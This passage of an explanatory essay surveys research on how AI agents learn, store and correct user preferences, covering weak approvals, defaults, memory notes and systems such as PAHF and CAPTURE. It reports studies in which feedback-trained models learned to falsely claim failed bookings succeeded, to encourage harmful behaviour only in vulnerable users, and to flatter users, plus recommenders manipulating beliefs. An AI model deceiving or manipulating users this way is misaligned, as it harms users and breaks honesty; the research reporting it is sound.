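The choice set is one part of an agent's model of how people behave, and every such model is somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how far a small error in the model can distort what the agent infers. They show that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error is enough to mislead the agent badly. For any record of actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard someone presses a pedal, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the agent's inference is more than half its maximum. However, this hypothetical person departs from the model at exactly the actions the agent happened to record, which would be very unlikely in practice.

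Under milder conditions, a better model guarantees a better limit on the error:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) E[*D*(π\* ‖ π̃)].

The left side is the average squared distance between the preference the agent infers, θ̃, and the person's actual preference, θ\*. On the right, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's actual behaviour π\* departs from the assumed behaviour π̃, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving this divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The constant *c* comes from the main condition, that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the preference. Roughly, an option that becomes less attractive as a preference grows must not become attractive again as that preference grows further. For example, someone who already chooses chocolate over vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because they have come to like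 chocolate even more. Most everyday choices seem to fit this condition, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

They also assume that the evidence points to a single preference. The three cheap hotels don't meet this condition, so the result doesn't cover the ambiguity described above. The limit also applies only on average over many possible records, so an agent with three answers from one person may still do worse.

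Experiments supported the more hopeful result. Simulated people who were short-sighted, or who overestimated their control over events, caused only small errors when their behaviour was close to the assumed model. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers moved the assumed model closer to how the players flew, the agent's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved. But the agent inferred only one number, and the researchers combined the ten players into one average player, so the test provides little evidence about learning one person's many preferences.

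Getting the *kind* of bias right seems to matter most. In *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind harmed the agent's inferences far more than the biases themselves did when the agent knew about them. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a poor reward because a better one was out of sight. An agent that took them for an ordinary, slightly careless decision-maker inferred that the poor reward was nearly as good as the better one. A travel assistant could make the same error with a user who always books the lowest advertised fare and then pays extra for a bag. The user may look only at the first price, but the assistant could infer from their bookings that they like basic fares.

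The assistant could treat "looks only at the first price" as one more hypothesis and wait for evidence, but evidence of this sort may never come. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a person who repeatedly chooses among options, such as hotel chains, and learns from how each stay turns out. The biased person remembers a good stay as good with probability *u* and a bad stay as good with probability *v*. If a fraction μ of a chain's stays are really good, this person experiences the fraction

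ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ).

With *u* = 0.9, *v* = 0.5 and μ = 0.6, the result is 0.74. The person will therefore behave exactly like an unbiased guest of a chain where 74% of stays are good. If the two start with the same expectations and choose in the same way, an observer who sees only their choices can only guess which is which, however long it watches. An assistant that knew from other guests how good the chain was would have more information to tell them apart.

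Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. In the same paper, someone who discounts bad experiences more heavily the surer they are may stay with an inferior option forever. An observer can expose this bias by arranging enough bad outcomes that an unbiased person would switch. The proof shows that a finite number is enough, but users would not want an assistant to book them a series of bad hotels. The assistant could instead ask what they thought of their last stay, though the same bias will affect the answer.

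### Approval from someone who isn't checking

Agents often ask for approval before they act, but figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that an approval can be weak evidence of what the user prefers. Users approve 97% of requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for permission to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents.

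Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97% does not prove that people approve without reading. A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. People may take more care with their own files than the testers did in an environment built for the study, and Anthropic was arguing for asking users less often. Still, an obviously dangerous command should be easier to catch than a slightly wrong hotel choice.

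To see what this does to learning, suppose the assistant has a stored hotel preference that is as likely to be right as wrong. It makes ten bookings with it, and the user approves them all. Assume that the user always approves a booking that is right, and approves one that is wrong 86.4% of the time. That miss rate is borrowed from the testers for illustration, since nobody knows how it compares with the rate for hotel bookings. After ten approvals, the probability that the preference is right is

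0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.864¹⁰) ≈ 0.81.

A single approval from a reviewer who catches 90% of errors is worth more:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

The less careful user would have to approve sixteen bookings to provide as much evidence. If that user caught only 5% of errors, as the testers did late in a session, ten approvals would raise the probability to 63%.

Even these figures overstate the evidence, because the calculation assumes the ten approvals are independent. A user who never looks at the location will miss the same mistake ten times. In that case, ten approvals are no stronger evidence than one, and one approval raises the probability from 50% to about 54%.

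The assistant should weight each approval or rejection by how carefully the user considered it. Approval of a plan deserves more weight than approval of the fortieth command in an afternoon, and a user who changes one detail of a booking before approving it has evidently read at least part of it. A rejection is strong evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what. The assistant also has to guess how careful the user was. It can look at how long they took to respond, but a user who took four minutes may have been doing something else.

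Careful users may also approve of an assistant partly because it agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 participants talked to assistants with assigned opinions and personalities, and found those that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. People show this tendency less clearly when they compare two replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments about chatbot replies. Depending on the collection, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 16–36% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 14–25%. In the rest, the two replies were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, so it may have been largely justified. Inattention therefore seems the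 more serious problem with approvals, at least for everyday tasks.

### Questions and defaults that suggest their own answer

Some of the evidence an agent collects reflects its own suggestions. A question that names $200 can raise the hotel budget a user accepts, and "Shall I book the usual aisle seat?" can get a yes from someone who would have said "window" if asked which seat they wanted.

Defaults have the same effect even when the agent doesn't ask a question. Suppose a hotel form has the breakfast box already ticked. If 40% of users want breakfast and leave the tick alone, and half of the other 60% also leave it because they didn't notice it or couldn't be bothered to change it, the box stays ticked for 70% of users. An assistant that records "wants breakfast" for all of them will be wrong about 30 in every 70, or 43%.

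However, a user who unticks the box gives clear evidence of not wanting breakfast, since nobody who wants it does that in this example. Overriding a default reveals far more about a user's preference than accepting it, and an agent that stores both as "user's choice" loses that distinction.

The assistant can then reinforce its own error. Once it has stored "wants breakfast", it ticks the box on the next form too. The user leaves it ticked again, and the assistant counts this as a second piece of evidence, even though it suggested breakfast both times. After ten hotels, the stored preference looks well supported, although the user may never have thought about breakfast.

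The assistant can avoid some of the bias from how it asks by using open questions, leaving boxes empty, or changing which option comes first each time. If the user takes the aisle seat wherever it appears in the list, the assistant can tell that they prefer aisle seats and aren't just taking the first option out of impatience. This comparison needs several occasions, so it can't help with a choice the user makes once, such as a honeymoon hotel. Changing the defaults can also hurt the user, because a good default saves effort and a bad one may leave them paying for breakfasts they don't eat. For most decisions it is probably enough to store the question and the default with the answer, and to give little weight to an answer that only repeats what was suggested.

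### Silence

Users don't report every small annoyance, because complaining takes effort. Suppose dismissing a needless confirmation message takes 0.02 units of effort and complaining takes 0.15. On any one task, the user is better off dismissing the message without complaining. Over twenty tasks, the dismissals add up to 0.40, so a single complaint at the start would save effort if the assistant remembered it. But a user who doesn't know that the assistant learns from complaints has no reason to make one. The assistant then infers from the silence that the user welcomes the confirmations.

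Many experiments leave out users who don't give feedback. The simulated users in *MultiSessionCollab* objected whenever the agent violated a preference, and CLIPR needs the user to judge every decision. Agents that learn well from such feedback may learn much less from people who let mistakes pass without comment.

Users also can't object to the omission of an option they don't know about. If the assistant never shows a quieter hotel at the same price, the user can't tell that it overlooked one, so their silence is not evidence of how much they care about noise.

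Treating silence as disapproval also causes errors, such as undervaluing clarifying questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a chatbot in everyday public use, reports a trial of models that predict whether a user will give a reply a thumbs-up. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, users often gave the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed instead of to the question. The models therefore favoured long answers over questions. This evidence from real users supports Laidlaw and colleagues' argument that training on people's ratings discourages clarifying questions.

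An assistant can make it easier to object, for instance with a "less of this" button. It can also occasionally ask about a specific habit, such as "Do you still want a confirmation for every booking?", but asking too often would also annoy the user. Such questions won't reveal that the user would have preferred a hotel they never saw, and a polite user may say that everything is fine.

### When the agent changes what the user wants

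Besides misreading a user's preference, an agent can change it through its actions. If the agent always books the same hotel chain, the user may get used to it, stop comparing it with others and rate each stay a little higher. The agent's record then improves, even though the user might have been happier with another chain.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical account of the problem. The assistance game described earlier keeps θ, what the person wants, fixed. In their version, each of the agent's actions *a* can change both the state of the world *s* and the person's θ, with probabilities

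*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ).

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a believer, and to a believer each one is worth +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each made at the time he sees the item, will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead, because the first exposure loses 100 and the next two gain 200. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

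One remedy is to judge everything by what Bob wanted at the start, which works if he starts as a sceptic. But if he was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because the system can then ignore every objection he made along the way. Making the system short-sighted removes the incentive to convert Bob, but not every incentive to influence people. A system that looks only one step ahead will still offer clickbait, because readers don't lose trust in it until after that step.

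Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, and each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of Bob would be at least as well off as with no system at all, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved the problem in theory.

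*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting a system's influence according to the person's meta-preferences, meaning what they want their preferences to become and how much they are willing to let a system change them. A user might welcome an assistant that encourages them to take the train but not one that makes them fonder of expensive hotels. This rightly leaves the decision to the user, but the agent has to learn meta-preferences from the same sort of answers as any other preference. It can misread them in the same ways, and it may also influence them.

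There is some evidence that conversations with AI shift what people want and think. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI in an experiment were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice straight after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. Changes of opinion can last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers instructed GPT-4o to persuade people on British political issues, and 36–42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. These results show that such influence is possible, but they don't measure how much an ordinary assistant has, since one that books travel, for example, isn't trying to persuade anybody.

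### Training on the user's reactions

The pressure to influence users is much stronger if developers train a model directly on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the user asks for a booking and the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the failure. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

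In a therapy setting, only some of the simulated users, the vulnerable ones, rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give the rest proper advice, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. This is a kind of personalisation, since the model used information about each user to predict what would please them. It also makes the harmful behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely distinguished the model trained with 2% vulnerable users from the original.

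The usual safeguards only partly helped. Mixing in ordinary safety training data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the total. Filtering out bad conversations with another model before training stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then steered more users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows what training on flawed feedback can do, but doesn't measure how often real feedback is flawed in this way. Public chatbots provide milder evidence of the same problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it later withdrew because the model flattered users. Among other changes, the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that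 the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its early assessment was that changes to memory may also have contributed.

Users in *CharacterFlywheel* tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the models that predicted their feedback learned to favour flattery. The team tried to train on these predictions directly, without success, and then used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies. Another production system improved when its developers trained it on users' positive reactions, but *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that they had to balance the gains against the model's tendency to exploit the signal.

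An assistant that learns by writing notes does not go through this training with each user, but the model it runs on may already have been trained this way. Williams and colleagues also point out that a chatbot's memory could let a user's reactions teach it harmful behaviour that appears only with that user.

### Stored profiles and excessive agreement

Even without further training, what an agent remembers about a user can make it too agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. This matters for an agent that learns preferences because a user's beliefs can end up in the same memory as their tastes. The agent should follow "prefers an aisle seat" but check "thinks the basic fare includes a bag." If the belief is wrong and the agent acts on it, the user will arrive at the airport with a suitcase the fare doesn't cover.

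Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, written to invite agreement. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as going along with a false claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. It rose in every model, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase came from the profile matching the user, not from the extra text. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

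*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models gave personal advice with and without a memory profile of the user. The profiles were drawn from the conversations of 38 people, who each talked to a chatbot for two weeks, and a language model judged whether the advice was too agreeable. With the profile, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. The GPT 5.1 result may mean that newer models are less affected, but one model is weak evidence for that.

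Memory systems cause part of the problem, because their notes tend to keep what the user claimed and leave out the assistant's reply that it was wrong. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken view, then tested whether models that had first answered a question correctly would switch to the user's answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time when it had only notes made by the memory product Mem0. With notes from two other systems, it switched 34.3% and 18.1% of the time. On scientific and medical questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

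When the simulated user accepted the correction during the conversation, the rate with Mem0's notes fell from 42.1% to 6.9% on the moral questions. When the user's original view was right, notes from the three systems led models to change a wrong answer to the right one in 72–87% of cases. The models relied heavily on whatever the notes contained, true or false, so sycophancy alone doesn't explain the results.

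A user's old opinion can affect a model's answer even if the new question doesn't mention it. In a preliminary test for *MemSyco-Bench*, researchers put a remembered but mistaken belief before a neutral factual question. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the worst affected of three models, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by including the assistant's side of the conversation when making notes, or by summarising the whole exchange instead of extracting single remarks. In the baggage example, the note would then read "Thought the basic fare included a bag; the assistant explained that it does not." An agent can also leave the profile out when a question is purely factual, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. But many requests mix facts with preferences. For example, an agent choosing a fare for someone who always travels with a suitcase needs the profile.

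In *PersistBench* (2026), all five models tested were substantially less sycophantic with memory switched off, but they were still judged sycophantic about 30% of the time. Some of those judgments may have been wrong, because the judge could see the user's stored beliefs even when the model could not.

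## Finding and correcting stored preferences that are wrong or out of date

An agent normally asks a question when it is unsure what the user wants. A stored preference removes that uncertainty even if it is out of date or was wrong from the start, so the agent doesn't ask the question that would expose the mistake. Suppose the agent stored "aisle seat" in March, but by September the user prefers the window. When the user asks for a flight, the agent finds the note and books the aisle without asking. It will do the same on every later flight unless something other than its own uncertainty makes it reconsider. Lu and colleagues observe that stored text does not by itself indicate whether a preference is still current.

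### PAHF

Liang and colleagues at Meta and Princeton designed their agent, PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback), partly for this problem, and released it in February 2026. It follows the cycle of question, action and correction described earlier. It asks at most one question per task, and only if the request is ambiguous and no stored note clarifies it.

To store an answer or correction, a language model discards anything that contains no personal information, such as "thank you", and condenses the rest into a short note. The agent then finds the most similar existing note. If the similarity is above a threshold, the model merges the two notes, and the merged text replaces the old note. Otherwise, the agent adds the new note separately.

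This rule can leave an outdated preference in place. If the correction is worded too differently from the old note, the agent keeps both, and a later search may return the wrong one. If the notes are similar enough to merge, the model is instructed to write a summary that includes both. That suits an exception, such as "tea when sleepy", but not a replacement, where the old preference should disappear. In the printed examples, though, the model dropped the old preference. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes the search problem for one simulated user whose food preferences changed over 20 tasks. Similarity search could not rank outdated records lower, and it often missed relevant ones. An agent that kept a summary up to date earned a reward 0.18 higher.

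### Changing the preferences halfway

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF in four phases, all with simulated users. In the first, the agent starts with no notes and learns from feedback as it works through a set of tasks several times. In the second, it handles new requests from the same users without feedback, so it has to rely on its notes. The researchers then change the users' preferences and repeat the original tasks with feedback. Finally, they test the agent on new requests, again without feedback.

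The household test had 40 users with 30 tasks each per phase, and the shopping test had 20 users with 45. In the household test, the researchers reversed each user's preferences. For example, someone who drank herbal tea when drowsy, in order to rest, now wanted an energy drink to stay awake. In the shopping test, they reshuffled which product features each user liked. The agent had to choose one of three products or buy nothing, and a product was right only if the user accepted every feature listed. These are the shares of new requests the agents got right:

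| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household test, the agent that could only ask questions ended up worse than one with no memory. It rarely asked anything during the third phase, even though its notes were systematically wrong. The agents that received corrections recovered almost completely. Questions mainly reduced mistakes while the agents were learning and added little to final accuracy, as they had before the change.

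The design of the test exaggerates how much worse an outdated memory is than none. The score of the agent without a memory rose from 32.3% to 44.8% although it had learned nothing. Liang and colleagues had deliberately given the original users unusual preferences, and reversing an unusual preference often produces a common one, such as wanting something with caffeine when drowsy, which most people would guess. The drop from 54.1% to 35.7% for the agent with the outdated memory is better evidence of harm, because it came even though the right answers had probably become easier to guess.

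In the shopping test, the question-only agent did much better after the preferences changed than before, and scored about twice as high as the agent with no memory. This may be because products have several features and the agent could ask only one question per task, so its notes still had gaps that prompted it to ask. All the agents with a memory improved on this test, perhaps because they had a second round of practice. Question-only agents therefore do not always get worse when preferences change, and an outdated memory is not always worse than none. In both tests, however, agents that received corrections scored 11 to 33 percentage points higher after the change than the one that only asked.

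The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, for both the agent and the language-model users. Liang and colleagues also ran the agent on GPT-4.1, which is about a year newer. With that model, the agent that learned only from corrections scored 77.1% on the household test after preferences changed, but the agent that only asked questions still fell from 52.8% to 35.1%. The stronger model learned more from corrections but was no better at detecting outdated notes. Today's models are far more capable, but they still need some sign that a preference has changed.

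The simulated users also made the change unusually easy to learn. In the printed examples, they tell the agent what they used to prefer, what they prefer now, and that they have changed their mind. A real user who gets tea instead of coffee may drink it without correcting the agent.

### How mistakes add up

A theorem by Liang and colleagues extends their earlier result, with *k* *m*-way questions on each of γ*T* ambiguous tasks, to a user whose preferences change at most *K* times. The expected number of mistakes is then

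*O*(*K* + γ*Tm*⁻ᵏ).

The first term counts mistakes caused by outdated notes. Each change in the user's preferences causes one mistake, because the agent corrects itself after the first complaint. The second term counts tasks that were still ambiguous after the agent asked its questions.

Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are ambiguous, the agent asks two four-way questions on each ambiguous task, and the user's preferences change three times. The expression then gives 3 + 30/4², or about 4.9 mistakes. The *O* means that the theorem ignores constant factors, so 4.9 indicates the scale of the problem and is not a forecast. With one question per ambiguous task, as in the experiments, the figure would be 3 + 30/4 = 10.5. Asking a second question lowers the figure by between five and six mistakes but requires 30 more questions, and the theorem does not count the user's effort in answering.

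An agent that never learns from corrections can do much worse. Liang and colleagues prove this with a case where there are two possible actions and the right one switches once, at a random time. The requests look the same before and after the switch, so the agent cannot tell when to change its behaviour. It makes at least 25 mistakes on average over 100 tasks, and at least 50 over 200.

The proof assumes, however, that an agent asks no questions when its tasks are unambiguous. An agent that occasionally asked the user whether an old note was still correct could discover the change without waiting for a complaint. The agent needs a source of information that does not depend on its being uncertain, such as a scheduled question.

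The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Preferences change abruptly and stay fixed in between.
- Users answer questions truthfully, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly.
- Users correct every mistake, truthfully and clearly enough for the agent to identify the right action.
- One correction is enough to put the agent right on every later unambiguous task until the next change.

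The assumption that users correct every mistake matters most. If they report only one mistake in four, at random, the agent makes four mistakes on average before it learns of each change, so three changes produce twelve mistakes instead of three. Users are especially likely to let small annoyances pass, so the agent may never learn about those. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no way to deal with mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

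One correction is also rarely enough. A user who changes employer may need a cheaper hotel, a different departure airport and later meetings, but a complaint about the hotel reveals only the first. But few people reverse most of their preferences at once the way the household users did. The simulated users in MemPABench changed a setting in only five of 99 sessions. When most notes are still right, an agent that distrusts all of them after one complaint will ask many needless questions.

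### What a correction should change

Suppose the user changes an aisle seat to a window seat on an overnight flight. They may now prefer window seats in general, they may want one only when they plan to sleep, or they may have wanted to sit next to a colleague. If the assistant changes the stored preference from "aisle" to "window", it will be wrong on the next short flight unless the user's general preference has changed.

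*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a system that chooses among six responses when a new claim contradicts a stored note. It can keep the old note, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, hold the new claim back until more evidence arrives, or ask the user. A held-back claim cannot affect the agent's replies, and the system deletes it after about two weeks if nothing confirms it.

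The researchers tested this on 480 artificial conversations with 96 simulated users, using two small models to write the replies. Some users changed their minds, while others were sarcastic, made typing errors or gave only weak hints. An agent that favoured the most recent statement followed 85.7% of the real changes but also mistook 41.2% of the other remarks for changes. For CAPTURE, the figures were 83.5% and 8.9%. When a preference differed between situations, CAPTURE limited the note to the right situation 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a system that replaced any note the user contradicted.

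Most of this improvement came from training on labelled examples of each kind of statement. A simpler system trained on the same examples followed 82.1% of real changes and accepted 12.4% of false ones. The same generator produced the training examples and the test, so part of the skill may be specific to that generator. A second test therefore replayed the conversations of 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks. On average, they rated replies based on CAPTURE's memory slightly higher (4.1) than those from the system that always replaced notes (3.8).

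CAPTURE asks the user a question when it is too uncertain which of the other responses is right. Hossain and colleagues prove a condition for when asking is better than any rule for deciding without asking: the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm done by a wrong decision, plus the chance of a wrong answer must be lower than the chance of deciding wrongly without asking. If the assistant would misread the change of seat 30% of the time, the user's answer is wrong 5% of the time, and the burden of asking is 0.15, the assistant should ask, because 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, which is less than 0.30. "Is that for all flights or just overnight ones?" is also easy to answer while the user still has the booking open.

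CAPTURE had a limit of about one question every twelve exchanges. It asked at 70% of the points labeled as needing a question, and 79% of its questions came at those points. Without questions, the share of real preference changes it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points.

### Lowering confidence with age

A contradiction at least alerts the agent that something may have changed. If the user says nothing, the agent needs another reason to doubt its notes, and their age can provide one. CAPTURE calculates its confidence in a note as

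*c* = *c*₀*s* e^(−λ*d*),

where *c*₀ is its confidence when it stored the note, *s* is an adjustment between 0 and 1 that the system learns, and *d* is the number of days since something last confirmed the note. The rate λ depends on the type of note. It is 0.01 for lasting preferences, 0.1 for preferences tied to a project or situation, and 0.5 for temporary goals. If *s* stays the same, confidence halves in about 69 days, 7 days and a day and a half respectively.

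Separating notes in this way let the system follow 5.4 percentage points more of the real changes. But the researchers chose the rates by trying several on artificial conversations, and 69 days is probably much too short for a seat preference that someone has had for years. As with the pre-ticked breakfast box, a booking that only follows the assistant's own note should not count as confirmation.

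Events are often more useful than age for judging whether a stored preference is out of date. If a user mentions a new employer, the agent has reason to check the hotel budget that day, even if the note is only a week old. Recording what a preference depends on, such as "limit set by employer", makes this easier.

When a stored fact has a natural end date, an agent can use the current date to tell that it is out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, acknowledges that the older saved memories tended to go stale. The new system revises its notes in the background, so after July it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to describe a past trip. OpenAI reports that this improved results on its own tests of whether ChatGPT accounts for time. The date alone can't show that a preference has changed, such as when a traveller no longer likes aisle seats.

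### Asking again

When an agent becomes less confident in a note, it can decide whether to check the note the same way it decides whether to ask any other question. In the earlier seat example, the wrong seat lost 0.4 and asking a question lost 0.15. For a single flight, checking the stored preference is worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%. If the user will take three flights and would not otherwise report a wrong seat, the threshold falls to 12.5%, because one answer applies to all three.

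Now suppose the assistant is about to book a non-refundable hotel, and relying on an outdated budget would lose 5. The threshold is then 0.15/5, or 3%. Even if the assistant is 95% sure the budget is current, it should check, because the 5% chance that the budget is outdated is above the threshold. Agents should therefore confirm old notes before actions that would do a lot of harm if the notes were wrong.

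Checking at fixed intervals is simpler, but it can quickly become a nuisance. If checking each note takes 0.15 units of the user's effort, reviewing forty notes would take 6 units, as much as the user would lose from fifteen wrong seats. The assistant could instead check a few notes every few months, choosing old ones that it uses often and whose errors the user might not notice. It could also ask about a note when the user is already thinking about the subject. During a hotel booking, for example, it takes little effort to answer "I have $250 as your limit for New York. What should it be for this trip?"

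A leading question such as "Do you still want an aisle seat?" is a risky way to check a stored preference, because the user may say yes without thinking and the assistant would then record an outdated note as newly confirmed. An open question is safer when a wrong note could do serious harm.

### Tracing an action to a note

A correction is useful only if the assistant applies it to the stored preference that caused the mistake. Suppose the user complains that a hotel is far from their meetings. The assistant may have chosen it because of the user's budget, or because of an old note that the user likes quiet streets. If the note caused the choice but the assistant raises the budget instead, the next hotel will be more expensive and just as far away.

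The simplest safeguard is to record which notes the agent read before each action. But a model may read a note without using it. CAPTURE therefore tests each note that a reply cites by removing it and generating the reply again:

influence of a note = score with all notes − score without that note.

If the reply stays the same, the system stops citing the note as a reason. This made its explanations more accurate, raising its score on a standard measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken citations from 0.58 to 0.79. The test takes extra computing time, but an agent could run it only on actions that the user has questioned.

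Testing stored notes by removing one at a time can miss duplicates. If one note contains "aisle seat" and another contains "likes to sit by the aisle", removing either one leaves the booking unchanged, so neither appears to have affected it. An agent that adds a separate note whenever a merge fails could easily have such pairs, so it should remove similar notes together during the test.

Users can also do some of this tracing themselves. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a personalised reply may be followed by a list of the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it. Depending on the source, the user can correct it, delete it or mark it as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the reply.

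### Letting users inspect and edit memory

A user who can see a wrong note can fix it before it causes a mistake. In 2026, both ChatGPT and Claude let users view and correct what they have stored. ChatGPT offers a summary of what it may use to personalise replies. Users can type a correction, highlight a passage to change it, or tell ChatGPT in a chat that something is outdated. But the summary can omit details that still affect replies, so checking it may not reveal every error.

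Claude lists what it remembers by topic. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can edit or delete any topic, and that the change applies to every later conversation. They can also pause memory or erase it all. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude's chat and Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, now share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud. Mistakes and corrections in that memory therefore affect both.

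These controls help only people who look for them, and many users may not know to look because they never asked for the notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory and found that only 84 (4%) came from an explicit request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined chat histories donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of entries without a detectable command. ChatGPT also tended to record passing symptoms as permanent traits. Both studies looked at ChatGPT's older saved memories. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", so they may have missed some that were phrased in other ways.

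Some people don't know that such a memory exists. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China who used chatbots. Some believed memory lasted only for one conversation, others thought their chats became part of the model's training data, and one was unsure whether the feature existed. Participants wanted to be able to review, edit and delete what a chatbot remembered. But someone who thinks closing the chat erases everything has no reason to check for outdated notes.

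People who know about the notes may still not read them. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 software developers who regularly used coding agents. As their instruction files grew, 11 of them rarely read the files in full and could not confirm which rules the agent followed. The researchers then built a tool that lets developers review the agent's notes while working. The agent proposes each new note for approval and shows which notes it is using, and the developer can edit notes or limit them to one project.

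In a study with 132 people, those using this tool did better on programming tasks than those whose agent had automatic memory or a hand-written file. They also checked and changed the memory far more often, but did not report a heavier workload. An exploratory analysis suggested that the tool helped mainly by giving people a more accurate idea of what the agent remembered. The participants may have been more attentive than usual because they were working on assigned projects, although nine developers also used the tool in their own work for a week. None of these studies measured how often ordinary users open a memory page. The results suggest that it is better to show the relevant note, such as "Aisle seat, from your answer in March", beside the action than to rely on people to visit a settings page.

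### Deleting a preference everywhere

A user who wants the agent to forget a preference may have to delete it from several places. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. OpenAI advises users to remove both, along with any files or connected apps that contain the information. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. In Claude's current memory, deleting a conversation also leaves the notes made from it, which users have to delete separately.

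A standing rule can prevent some unwanted notes. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 cases in which people wanted an AI to forget something they had told it. They grouped these into 15 kinds of information and built a filter that keeps conversations about the kinds a user selects out of memory. The 15 people who tested it found it easier to use and more trustworthy than deleting notes afterwards. The filter blocks the whole conversation by default, so an agent could lose a useful seat preference because the user mentioned an illness while booking.

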